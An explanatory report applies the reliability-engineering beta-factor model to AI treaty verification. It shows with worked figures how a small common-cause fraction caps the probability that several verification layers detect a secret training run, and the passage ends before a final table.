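# How a small common-cause fraction caps detection probability in multi-layer AI treaty verification

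## Why do several verification layers seem to promise near-certain detection?

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence. Many proposals focus on training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, because the largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months and are hard to hide. So far, treaties that cap such runs have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for a single run.

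A treaty limit does little good if the signatories cannot tell whether the others are keeping to it, so much of the literature is about verification. It borrows two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the state whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the party that checks, which could be a rival government or an international agency. No method of checking is foolproof, so the proposals combine several, in the hope that one will catch a violation that another misses. By this reasoning, a handful of decent checks add up to near-certain detection. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to real checks only if they fail independently of one another.

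### One secret training run, five ways to catch it

Suppose a state signs a treaty that bans training runs above some size, and then secretly carries one out. It might use a data centre the verifier already knows about and declare the work as something harmless, such as serving an existing model to customers, or it might use a site it never declared. An article in War on the Rocks considers a similar case, an agreement between the United States and China to declare every run above a set size in advance, and calls it deliberately demanding.

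Five verification layers stand in the state's way. (A *verification layer* is one way of catching a violation that should work without help from the others.)

With chip attestation, AI chips produce signed records of their own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software signs certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, and a secure counter on the chip would show whether any certificate was missing. The verifier compares the certificates with what the state declared. Three months of undeclared training should leave either certificates that contradict the declaration or a gap where certificates are missing.

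Power monitoring works at two scales. Across an electricity grid, analysts look for sites with a high, flat, round-the-clock load. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips commonly used as a unit of measure, draw about 130 megawatts. Inside a known data centre, meters record the chips' power draw from moment to moment, and the verifier checks whether the pattern fits the declared work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) plain-language *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper lists power draw among the outside signs that could separate training from other uses. But the load alone reveals little about what a site does. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, in a utility's records, a 10-megawatt data centre blends in with cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills.

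*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes on-site inspections in which inspectors match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as both established and invasive. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about, so for an undeclared data centre this layer needs a lead from elsewhere, such as satellite images.

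Whistleblower programmes rely on large projects needing many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres. A programme offers these workers a protected channel and perhaps a reward. Because a determined state could block the channel, Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees make routine visits to an office guarded by the verifier, so that no one stands out by going.

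National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and hack networks without the prover's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes a long precedent for national monitoring in arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START, which expressly allowed each side to use its own technical means and forbade the other to interfere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices nuclear safeguards, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

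All five layers are common in verification proposals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, seven include on-site inspectors, five include power monitoring, five include whistleblower protection, four include on-chip mechanisms, and four include human intelligence.

### Multiplying the misses

A layer's *miss rate*, *q*, is the probability that it fails to detect a given violation, whatever the reason. Its detection probability is 1 − *q*. The verifier detects the secret run if at least one layer raises a true alarm, so the run goes undetected only if every layer misses it. The probability of that is the *joint miss rate*.

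The calculations below assume that a layer either raises a true alarm or stays silent. This leaves out false alarms and ambiguous findings, both of which would matter a great deal in practice. A layer that accused every state every week would never miss a violation, but it would be useless because its alarms wouldn't distinguish violators from compliant states. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to inconclusive findings and how a verifier might respond to them, with options ranging from a polite request for clarification to a demand that the state switch off its data centres.

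For two layers, the joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the probability that the second layer misses *given that the first one has*. That is true of any two layers. The trouble is that nobody knows the second number. What people can hope to estimate is how often the second layer misses overall, and the two figures are the same only under *independence*, which means that one layer's miss says nothing about whether another will miss. If independence holds across the whole set, the miss rates simply multiply:

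joint miss rate = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If each of *n* layers independently misses a secret training run with probability *q*, the probability that they all miss it is *q*ⁿ. For example, if there are 1,000 secret runs and each layer detects 90 percent of them, the first layer misses 100. The second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1 of those 10, so the three layers together catch 999 of the 1,000 runs.

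| Independent layers | Joint miss rate (each layer detects 90%) | Detection probability (each layer detects 90%) | Detection probability (each layer detects 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 91% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.19% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.76% |

All of these figures, including the round 90 percent, are illustrations rather than estimates. No one has measured the detection rate of any verification layer of an AI treaty against a determined state.

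The calculation is appealing because each additional 90-percent layer cuts the joint miss rate tenfold. Six layers that each detect 70 percent of violations would together detect more than 99.9 percent, as would ten that each detect 50 percent. On this reasoning, a verifier who could never build one excellent detector could get the same result by combining mediocre ones. Finding that one layer was much weaker than claimed would also make little difference to the overall detection rate. If one of five 90-percent layers detected only 50 percent of violations, the joint miss rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000.

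The exponent in this rule should be the number of layers with some chance of catching the particular run, which may be smaller than the number listed in the treaty. If the state trains at an undeclared site, for example, meters on the servers of its declared data centres will miss the run every time. Their miss rate for that run is 1, so including them does not change the combined miss probability.

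Two detection layers are independent only if a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing. Independence is plausible when the layers work differently, as a power meter and a disgruntled engineer do, but that difference doesn't guarantee it. If learning that the power meters missed a run should make the verifier more pessimistic about whether an engineer will come forward, the two miss rates cannot be multiplied.

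### What the proposals claim

The main proposals make the argument in words and do not carry out this multiplication. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods and wrote that a combination could form a "Swiss cheese" model, with the strengths of one method covering the weaknesses of another. The model comes from accident research, where each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The paper also lists ways to evade each method. For example, a state could put its data centre inside a power plant to defeat energy monitoring, doctor the logs before an inspection, or keep the organisation small so that few people could talk. Because the list treats each method separately, it does not show whether a single precaution would get a state past several methods at once.

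Recent papers still favor layered verification. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that no single kind of sensor prevents evasion through underwater data centers and recommends an approach "where one layer compensates for the weaknesses of another". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that a layered architecture will have the best chance of success. Koopmanschap and Barten, more careful than most, specify that combining methods raises the detection probability further when the methods are independent of each other, but they do not quantify this. They also warn that if a state actively conceals its sites, hidden facilities with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

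Baker and colleagues describe the most developed version, with six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence. They place inspections for undeclared sites in a list of fifteen supplements, which they consider too limited in scope or too easy to get around to serve as layers. To define the layers, they started from more than 20 mechanisms and grouped those with similar assumptions and tradeoffs, making sure that each group covered every route to a violation, from false declarations to hidden data centres. A full version of any one layer could therefore verify compliance alone, and the other five would provide redundancy.

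That is a claim about what states could eventually build. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The authors expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could probably circumvent the chip-based, network and sensor layers, and they call the effectiveness of the three personnel layers unclear. They give no detection probability for any layer. Two footnotes use 90 percent as an example of how confident a verifier might become that a state is complying, which is different from the share of violations a layer would catch.

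Their analysis gives reasons both for and against expecting the layers to fail together. They argue that the layers protect one another. A state that wants to defeat chip attestation needs people to find a flaw in the hardware, tamper with the chips or slip an altered design into a factory, and each of those people could become a whistleblower or intelligence source. If that is right, a successful attack on the chips makes the personnel layers more likely to catch the run, and the true joint miss rate could be lower than the product of the layers' individual miss rates. They concede, though, that a state might use a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance. The argument is good only as long as the accomplices are numerous and free to talk.

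They also describe weaknesses that several layers share. Every technical mechanism needs hardware and software that are secure at every level, and all of them involve the same kinds of untrusted suppliers. All the personnel layers depend on a large human workforce, which could shrink as AI systems take over the engineering. The authors treat these weaknesses as problems to solve and do not estimate how often they would make several layers miss the same run.

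The word "largely" matters because the product rule requires full independence. It is not obvious what detection probability a verifier can expect when independence is only approximate.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from multiple safeguards depends on whether their failures are correlated. The paper is about techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to treaty verification. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The paper compares both cases with a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time, which is a hundred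 million times as likely to fail as the ten independent safeguards together but only a tenth as likely as the ten perfectly correlated ones.

Five treaty layers, each with a miss rate of 10 percent, would have a joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000 if their misses were independent and 1 in 10 if they always missed together. Real layers presumably fall somewhere between. The beta-factor model, a simple tool from reliability engineering, can show whether nearly independent layers perform almost as well as fully independent ones or much more like a single layer. It separates the misses a layer has on its own from those it shares with all the others.

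## How does a shared cause turn the product into a floor?

Nuclear engineers ran into the same problem in the 1970s. A reactor has several channels that can each trigger a shutdown, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives a very small probability that all of them fail. But a flood or a shared design error can disable them all. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, examined how such failures affect the reliability of redundant systems.

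The textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures* dates the study of such failures to risk analyses of nuclear plants in the early 1970s. Since the Reactor Safety Study, a large US assessment of reactor accidents, engineers have regarded them as a dominant reason why redundant systems fail (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013, *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*). Quantifying them was harder, and in 1975 Karl Fleming, then at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a shortcut. He divided a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those that affect every component in the group at once, and described the split with a single number, β. He didn't need to list the shared causes or model how each one works.

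The shortcut became standard practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included it, alongside more elaborate models, in NUREG/CR-5485, its 1998 guidelines on common-cause failures. Outside the nuclear industry, it is best known from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. In *Common Cause Failures*, the lecture slides for the textbook chapter, Rausand calls it the most commonly used model of common-cause failures and a preferred one in IEC 61508. Part 6 of the standard, IEC (2010), has an annex on estimating the effect of shared hardware failures, and the draft of its next edition, IEC (2025), keeps the beta factor.

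### From failed components to missed violations

The model also applies to a treaty, with a verification layer in place of the component and a violation in place of the emergency in which the component has to work. The layer fails when it misses the violation. The arithmetic is the same even though a component fails by malfunctioning, while a layer can work exactly as designed and still miss the violation because the state kept the evidence out of its reach.

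Reliability engineers apply the model to a group of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC still takes this definition from NUREG/CR-5485. The treaty counterpart is a *shared-cause group*, a set of layers that a single cause can blind. The derivation below puts all the layers in one group.

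Treaty layers are much less alike than identical pumps. This may well make common causes rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives an example from the safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One monitor may track electrical faults, another the beam's position and a third the particles the beam loses, yet all three may depend on the same equipment to dump the beam safely.

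Rausand splits a shared cause into two parts. The *root cause* explains why one item failed, and the *coupling factor* explains why the others failed with it. Suppose the prover has a mole in the verifier's headquarters. The mole reveals which flaws the verifier has overlooked in the chips, which power records its analysts study, when its inspectors will travel, which employees have contacted it and where the intelligence agencies have sources. The leak is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one office holds the plans for every layer. The prover can then arrange a secret run that none of the five layers will catch.

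Layers can also depend on each other without sharing a cause. If inspectors visit only sites flagged by power analysts, they will miss every site the analysts miss. Engineers usually treat such knock-on failures separately from common-cause failures, and a 1980 definition by Smith and Watson, which Rausand cites, explicitly excludes them. The beta-factor model has no term for them. The simplest remedy is to count those analysts and inspectors as one layer, because the inspectors can only check what the analysts already suspect.

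### Deriving the floor

Take *n* layers that each miss 10 percent of secret runs, and suppose that 3 percent of each layer's misses are the mole's doing. Both figures are illustrations. Out of 1,000 secret runs, a layer misses 100: 3 because of the mole and 97 for reasons of its own. In symbols, the miss rate *q* splits into a shared part and a separate part:

*q* = β*q* + (1 − β)*q*

Here β is the *beta factor*, the share of one layer's misses that come from a common cause.

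The two parts behave differently when the verifier adds a layer. The separate misses of one layer have no connection with those of another, so their probabilities multiply as before. The mole's 3 runs are the same 3 runs for every layer. A second layer catches none of them, and neither does a tenth. Adding the two parts gives the simple form of the result:

joint miss rate ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

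With two layers, the shared part contributes 0.3 percent and the separate part about 0.94 percent, for a joint miss rate of 1.24 percent. The product rule gives 1 percent.

This form is slightly off. The 97 separate misses all occur among the 997 runs that the mole did not touch, so the chance that a layer misses one of *those* runs is 97 in 997, or 9.73 percent, rather than 97 in 1,000. That is the number to multiply. Call it *r*, the probability that a layer misses a violation when no common cause is at work. Since a layer misses every violation that has a common cause and a fraction *r* of the rest,

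*q* = β*q* + (1 − β*q*)*r*

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (1 − β)*q* / (1 − β*q*)

The exact joint miss rate is then

joint miss rate = β*q* + (1 − β*q*)*r*ⁿ

For a single layer, the exact form gives *q*, as it should. For two layers, the mole hides 3 of the 1,000 runs from both. The first layer misses 97 of the other 997, or 9.73 percent, and the second misses the same share of those 97, which is 9.44 runs. The total is 12.44 runs in 1,000, or 1.244 percent, compared with 1.241 percent from the simple form. The simple form is always slightly low when there are two or more layers and some, but not all, of the misses are shared. The gap rarely matters at figures like these, but only the exact form keeps each layer's miss rate at *q* while multiplying the right probabilities.

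Each layer the verifier adds cuts the separate term, (1 − β*q*)*r*ⁿ, to less than a tenth of its previous size, and with ten layers it is below one in ten billion. The shared term, β*q*, does not depend on *n*, so it stays at 0.3 percent however many layers are added. The joint miss rate therefore falls towards 0.3 percent but never below it.

That is the *floor* on missed violations, and it puts a *ceiling* of 99.7 percent on detection. If ten such layers were fully independent, together they would miss one violation in ten billion. With the mole, they miss about 3 in every 1,000, roughly thirty million times as many.

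Dung and Mai compared the two extremes of this formula: fully independent layers (β = 0) and perfectly correlated layers (β = 1).

Engineers know well that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below the common-cause failure probability, as Jones (2025) states in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper. Jones also gives a rule of thumb that when failures are fairly rare and common causes matter, adding another identical unit beyond the first two or three usually improves reliability very little.

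The layers do not need equal miss rates for any of this. Write *c* for β*q*, the *common-cause rate*, meaning the share of all violations in which a common cause blinds every layer. If each layer has its own value of *r*, then

joint miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Sakharov gives the two-barrier version of this formula for the LHC. The probability that both barriers fail is *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc)*q*₁*q*₂, where *q*cc is the chance that a shared mechanism defeats both. *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the failure probabilities *when the shared mechanism is absent*, so they correspond to *r* in this report. Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration, not a general law of reliability, and also concludes that when barriers rarely fail on their own, even a small shared contribution can account for most of the combined failures.

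Apart from the common cause, the model still requires the layers' misses to be independent. If they are connected in some other way that β leaves out, the true joint miss rate could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

### Three percent of what?

A "common-cause fraction of 3 percent" can mean that β is 3 percent, so 3 percent of a layer's *misses* come from a common cause. It can also mean that *c* is 3 percent, so in 3 percent of all *violations* a common cause makes every layer fail. Since *c* = β*q*, and *q* is usually well below 1, β and *c* can differ by a factor of ten or so.

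In the mole example, β was 3 percent and the miss rate was 10 percent, so *c* was 3 percent of 10 percent, or 0.3 percent.

Suppose that the mole's information blinds every layer in 3 percent of violations (*c* = 3 percent), and that each layer misses 10 percent of the rest (*r* = 10 percent). Three layers then detect 96.903 percent of violations, four detect 96.990 percent and five detect 96.999 percent. The fifth layer, which might be a whole whistleblower programme, improves detection by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and no number of layers can reach the ceiling of 97 percent. Fully independent layers that each detect 90 percent of violations would reach 99.9 percent with three layers, 99.99 percent with four and 99.999 percent with five.

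Each of these layers misses the 3 percent of violations that the common cause hides, plus 10 percent of the other 97 percent, which raises its total miss rate from 10 percent to 12.7 percent. A common cause that hides 3 percent of violations therefore corresponds to a beta factor of 3 divided by 12.7, or about 24 percent, which is eight times the beta factor in the original example.

| Meaning of "3 percent" | Miss rate from all causes (*q*) | Beta factor (β) | Floor (*c*) | Ceiling (1 − *c*) |
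|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of a layer's misses come from a common cause | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| A common cause blinds every layer in 3% of violations | 12.7% | about 24% | 3% | 97% |

(All figures are illustrative.)

*c* equals β times the all-in miss rate *q*, which includes the common cause. If *q* were 10 percent and *c* were 3 percent, β would be 30 percent, and the ceiling would still be 97 percent.

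The conversion also shows that the ceiling depends on the layers' miss rate as well as on β. According to the product rule, ten layers that each detect half of all violations will together detect 99.9 percent. If β is 3 percent, *c* is 3 percent of the 50 percent miss rate, or 1.5 percent. The ten layers then detect about 98.4 percent, and the share of runs that escape rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000. The same β lowers the ceiling far more for mediocre layers than for good ones, because it applies to a higher miss rate.

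Rausand points out another awkward feature of β. The standard model holds the total failure rate constant, so entering a smaller β to reflect better protection against shared causes raises the calculated rate of separate failures, which makes no physical sense. In the treaty example, suppose better security at headquarters cuts *c* from 3 percent to 1 percent. The layers do their ordinary work as well as before, so *r* stays at 10 percent and each layer's miss rate, *q*, falls from 12.7 to 10.9 percent. An analyst who changed β but left *q* at 12.7 percent would in effect be assuming that the layers had become worse at their ordinary work. Rausand says people often forget to correct for this. A variant called the C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of separate ones, so that reducing shared failures also reduces the total.

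β can also rise when a layer improves. If the verifier improves its power meters and eliminates some of their separate misses, the mole is as effective as before and *c* does not change. But the total number of misses falls, so the shared ones make up a larger fraction of it. *c* is therefore the quantity to track for the ceiling, since β can change while the shared cause stays the same.

### The best layer's miss rate limits *c*

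The fraction *c* cannot exceed the best layer's total miss rate, because the best layer also misses any violation that a common cause hides from every layer. If the best layer misses 5 percent of violations, then *c* is at most 5 percent, however bad the other layers are.

This limit can be used to check whether estimates are consistent. For example, a verifier cannot consistently hold that its intelligence agencies miss only 2 percent of secret runs and that a common cause blinds every layer, including the agencies, in 3 percent of them. Either at least one figure is wrong or the agencies do not belong in the shared-cause group. The limit also means that, under the assumptions of the calculation, a set of layers never does worse than its best layer would alone.

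When the layers have different miss rates, there is no single β for the group. If *c* is 0.3 percent, β is 6 percent for a layer with a miss rate of 5 percent and 0.75 percent for a layer with a miss rate of 40 percent, because the same blinded violations make up a smaller share of the second layer's misses.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the best layer's miss rate, which a test can easily get wrong. A verifier might test its layers by staging mock violations at a data centre in a friendly country, where staff would hide a training run as well as they could while the verifier looked for it. But the exercise would have no mole passing on the verifier's plans, and without that common cause it would measure *r* instead of *q*. In the example where a common cause blinds every layer in 3 percent of violations, the test would give a miss rate of 10 percent when the true rate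 was 12.7 percent.

For a single layer, that error is modest and could easily be lost in the noise of a small trial. For five layers, multiplying the test results predicts that 1 violation in 100,000 will escape, but the true figure is about 3 in 100, some three thousand times higher. Testing all five layers together would not reveal the mistake, because with no common cause present, their misses would be independent and the results would appear to confirm the product rule.

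Engineers also worry about partial tests. Sakharov notes that a sensor at the LHC can pass its own test without showing that the signal path and the final protective action will work. An end-to-end test covers more of the chain, but it still has to be run under representative conditions. For a treaty, those would include a state trying to exploit whatever the layers have in common, which is hard to reproduce in a test with volunteers.

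### All layers or none

The model's main simplification is that a common cause blinds either every layer in the group or none. As Rausand explains, a failure in the beta-factor model involves either one item or all of them. The mole example fits this assumption because the leak covered all five layers, but a mole who knew only the inspection schedule would affect just one.

The *alpha-factor model* drops this restriction. It replaces the single β with a series of numbers, α₁, α₂ and so on, where αⱼ is the share of failure events that involve exactly *j* components. Troffaes and colleagues give a four-component example in which an analyst assumes, before seeing any data, that 95 percent of failure events involve one component, 3 percent involve two, 1.5 percent three and 0.5 percent all four.

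These are shares of *events*, whereas β is a share of one component's failures. Converting them means weighting each event by the number of components it takes out. After that weighting, about 11.6 percent of any one component's failures are shared with at least one other component, but only 1.9 percent are shared with all three others. Counting every shared failure in β would give 11.6 percent and place the floor about six times too high. Using 1.9 percent would get the floor right but leave out failures shared by only two or three components, which still matter when there are few components.

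A common cause can also weaken layers without disabling them. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room, where the damp makes every detector more likely to fail, though usually not at the same time. A treaty equivalent might be a state that watches its engineers more closely and guards its data centres more tightly, which would lower every layer's chance of detecting a violation without reducing it to zero.

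Suppose that in 3 percent of violations such a crackdown raises each layer's miss rate from 10 to 50 percent. Five layers would then all miss about 1 violation in 1,000, compared with 30 in 1,000 if the crackdown blinded them completely. For layers with the same overall miss rates, the product rule would give 1 in 57,000. This case has no strict floor, because each extra layer still catches half of what the others miss during a crackdown. But once the crackdown accounts for nearly all the joint misses, another layer only halves them, while an independent layer with the same overall miss rate would cut them to about a ninth.

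Reliability engineers have names for both patterns. A *lethal shock* makes every component fail, while in the *binomial failure rate* model each component has its own chance of surviving the shock. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) covers both kinds and calibrates 31 failure models to the same beta factor for *pairs* of components. Because so many models can agree about pairs, knowing how often two treaty layers miss together does not settle how often all five would.

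The richer models describe reality better but require more numbers as inputs. In the four-component example from Troffaes and colleagues, 35 of the 36 recorded failure events involved one component and the other involved two. From that record, the estimated share of events in which all four fail was either about 0.1 percent or 2.5 percent, depending on the analyst's starting assumptions. An AI treaty has no record of violations, so a verifier who chose the alpha-factor model would have to guess several numbers instead of the one that the beta-factor model requires.

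## What happens to three, four and five layers when a few percent of misses are shared?

The beta-factor model requires only a miss rate and a β, so it is easy to apply to treaty layers. Suppose each layer misses 10 percent of secret training runs, and 5 percent of those misses come from a cause that makes every layer miss the run. These figures, like all the miss rates and beta factors below, are illustrative.

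### Three layers, worked in full

The common-cause rate comes first, then the rate at which a layer misses when no common cause is at work, then the joint miss rate:

*c* = β*q* = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

*r* = (1 − β)*q* / (1 − β*q*) = 0.095 / 0.995 = 0.09548

joint miss rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*³ = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00087 = 0.00587

Three layers therefore detect 99.41 percent of secret runs. The product rule gives 99.90 percent.

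Out of 100,000 secret runs, the common cause hides 500 from every layer. Of the other 99,500, the first layer misses 9,500, the second misses 907 of those, and the third misses 87 of those. In total, 587 runs escape three layers, compared with 100 if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer misses 8 of the 87, and a fifth misses 1 of the 8, so the total falls to 508 and then to 501.

The fourth and fifth layers each still catch about 90 percent of the runs that the common cause doesn't hide, but few such runs are left by then.

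### From one percent to ten

The same calculation for other values of β, with each layer still missing 10 percent of violations, gives these detection probabilities:

| β | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers | Ceiling | Escapes with five layers, as a multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 99.90% | 99.99% | 99.999% | none | 1 |
| 1% | 99.80% | 99.89% | 99.90% | 99.9% | 101 |
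| 3% | 99.61% | 99.69% | 99.70% | 99.7% | 301 |
| 5% | 99.41% | 99.49% | 99.50% | 99.5% | 501 |
| 10% | 98.93% | 98.99% | 99.00% | 99.0% | 1,001 |

Even a β of 1 percent makes five layers miss about a hundred times as many violations as the product rule predicts. At 5 percent, the joint miss rate is about 6 times the product rule's prediction with three layers, 51 times with four and 501 times with five.

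In the table, changing β makes more difference than adding layers. Three layers with a β of 1 percent detect 99.80 percent of violations. With a β of 3 percent, detection cannot exceed 99.7 percent, however many such layers are used.

With a β of 5 percent, five layers detect 99.5 percent of violations, which would be an excellent rate for any treaty and is only half a percentage point below what the product rule predicts. But 500 times as many violations escape as the product rule predicts. The half-point difference matters little to a verifier who wants to know whether a given run will probably be detected. The factor of 500 matters to anyone who relies on the product rule's 99.999 percent, for example to argue that violations are so unlikely to escape that the treaty needs no other safeguard.

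A fifth 90-percent layer catches few additional runs, with or without a common cause. If all layers were independent, it would catch 9 more in every 100,000. With a β of 5 percent, it catches between 7 and 8 more. The common cause mainly changes the proportion of remaining escapes that the fifth layer removes, from nine-tenths to about 1.5 percent.

### Better layers make the product rule more wrong

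One might expect the problem to fade as the layers improve. In absolute terms it does, as long as β stays the same, but the product rule becomes a worse guide. With a β of 5 percent throughout:

| Miss rate of each layer | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers | Product rule, five layers | Escapes with five layers, as a multiple of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.74% | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99.99997% | about 8,000 |
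| 10% | 99.41% | 99.49% | 99.50% | 99.999% | 501 |
| 30% | 96.11% | 97.81% | 98.30% | 99.76% | 7 |
| 50% | 86.23% | 92.01% | 94.82% | 96.88% | 1.7 |

If the verifier halves each layer's miss rate from 10 to 5 percent, five independent layers would let through 32 times fewer violations, since 2⁵ is 32, but the floor only halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The ratio of the actual joint miss rate to the rate predicted under independence therefore rises sixteenfold, from about 500 to about 8,000. Once the floor accounts for nearly all the joint misses, this ratio is close to β/*q*ⁿ⁻¹, so with five layers it varies inversely with the fourth power of *q*.

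At the other end of the table, the product rule is tolerable. Five layers that each miss half of all violations detect 94.82 percent of them, and the product rule gives 96.88. With five excellent layers, however, multiplying the miss rates understates the combined miss rate by a factor of thousands. This is a problem for verification because people would most like to quote the combined figure when the layers are excellent.

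Comparing rows at a constant β assumes that an improvement removes shared and separate misses in the same proportion. If engineers halve each layer's miss rate *q* from 10 to 5 percent by removing only separate misses, *c* stays at 0.5 percent and β doubles to 10 percent. Five layers still detect 99.50 percent.

### When the floor takes over

The floor takes over at the point where shared misses start to outnumber the separate misses that happen to coincide. Setting the two terms of the exact formula equal, *c* = (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ, and solving for *n* gives

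*n* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) / ln *r*

For small *c* this is close to ln(β*q*) / ln((1 − β)*q*), which is easier to put into a calculator.

| | Layers miss 10% | Layers miss 30% | Layers miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| β = 5% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| β = 10% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A value of 2.3 means that separate misses still cause most escapes with two layers, but shared misses cause most of them with three. Beyond the takeover point, any further layer removes less than half of the remaining escapes, because more than half come from shared misses, which it cannot catch.

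With a β of 5 percent, adding layers beyond the third improves detection little if each layer misses 10 percent. If each misses 50 percent, even five layers do not quite reach the takeover point, and the fifth still raises detection by 2.8 percentage points. If the personnel layers (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) turn out to be as uncertain as Baker and colleagues fear, a treaty that relied on them early on would therefore have good reason to use all three and add more, at least until better technical layers became available.

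The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guideline for offshore safety systems, *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), describes the same pattern in engineering. It notes that common causes are often the main contributor to the failure of redundant systems, so analysts can often ignore independent failures. It makes an exception for equipment with relatively high failure rates. In one of its examples, a vessel's pressure relief fails on demand about 0.5 percent of the time and its automatic shutdown a little under 2 percent. A treaty layer that misses 30 percent of violations fails far more often than either, so an analyst who ignored independent misses would seriously underestimate the joint miss rate. For three such layers with a β of 5 percent, shared misses set a floor of 1.5 percent, but the joint miss rate is 3.9 percent.

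The guideline also says that multiplying failure probabilities across separate safety systems is appropriate when the systems are totally independent, but that this is "rarely the case" and the result is otherwise too optimistic. It notes that separate systems may be tested at the same time, stand close together, or share a hydraulic or electrical supply. Even so, several of its own worked examples multiply the failure probabilities of the shutdown system and the relief valves, and two of them list total independence as an assumption.

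### Two complications

The tables assume that a common cause disables every layer, however many there are. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association uses a variant in which β describes a pair of components and a correction factor reduces it for larger groups. This variant assumes that a cause that disables two components will often leave a third working. When one working component is enough, the factor is 0.5 for three components, 0.3 for four, 0.2 for five and 0.15 for six.

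For layers that each miss 10 percent of violations, with a β of 5 percent for each pair, these factors reduce the shared part from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent with three layers, 0.15 percent with four and 0.10 percent with five. This does soften the result, since the shared part now falls as the verifier adds layers, but it falls slowly. A sixth layer cuts it by a quarter, whereas an independent layer would cut the joint miss rate by nine-tenths. With five layers, the shared part is still 100 times the product of their miss rates. These figures slightly understate the joint miss rate because they leave out violations that some layers miss through a common cause and the others miss independently.

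The right version for a treaty depends on what causes the shared misses. A mole who knows the plans for every layer would also know the plans for a sixth, so the correction factors would not apply. A flaw in a chip supplier's products might affect three technical layers but not the whistleblowers. The factors come from experience with industrial equipment, so there is no particular reason to think their values carry over to treaty layers, but the direction of the correction seems plausible.

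Audit timing can make layers miss the same runs even when no single fault affects them all. Suppose the verifier audits every layer on the same day each year, and faults build up steadily between audits, so that each layer's miss rate climbs from zero to 20 percent and averages 10 percent. The layers are all at their worst in the weeks before the audit, so a secret run in those weeks is much more likely to escape all of them. Averaged over the year, three layers jointly miss 0.2 percent of runs, twice the 0.1 percent obtained by multiplying their average miss rates.

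The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the same factor of 2 for three safety systems tested together, and 1.33 for two. Extending the calculation gives 3.2 for four layers and 5.3 for five. Even the five-layer factor is small beside the factor of 501 from a β of 5 percent, and it does not put a floor under the probability of a miss.

### If one alarm is not enough

So far, a single true alarm has counted as detection. A government about to accuse a rival of breaking a treaty may well want a second source. If at least two layers have to raise the alarm, a violation escapes whenever a common cause is at work, and also whenever all the layers, or all but one, miss it separately:

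joint failure = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [*r*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *r*)*r*ⁿ⁻¹]

For layers that miss 10 percent, the results are:

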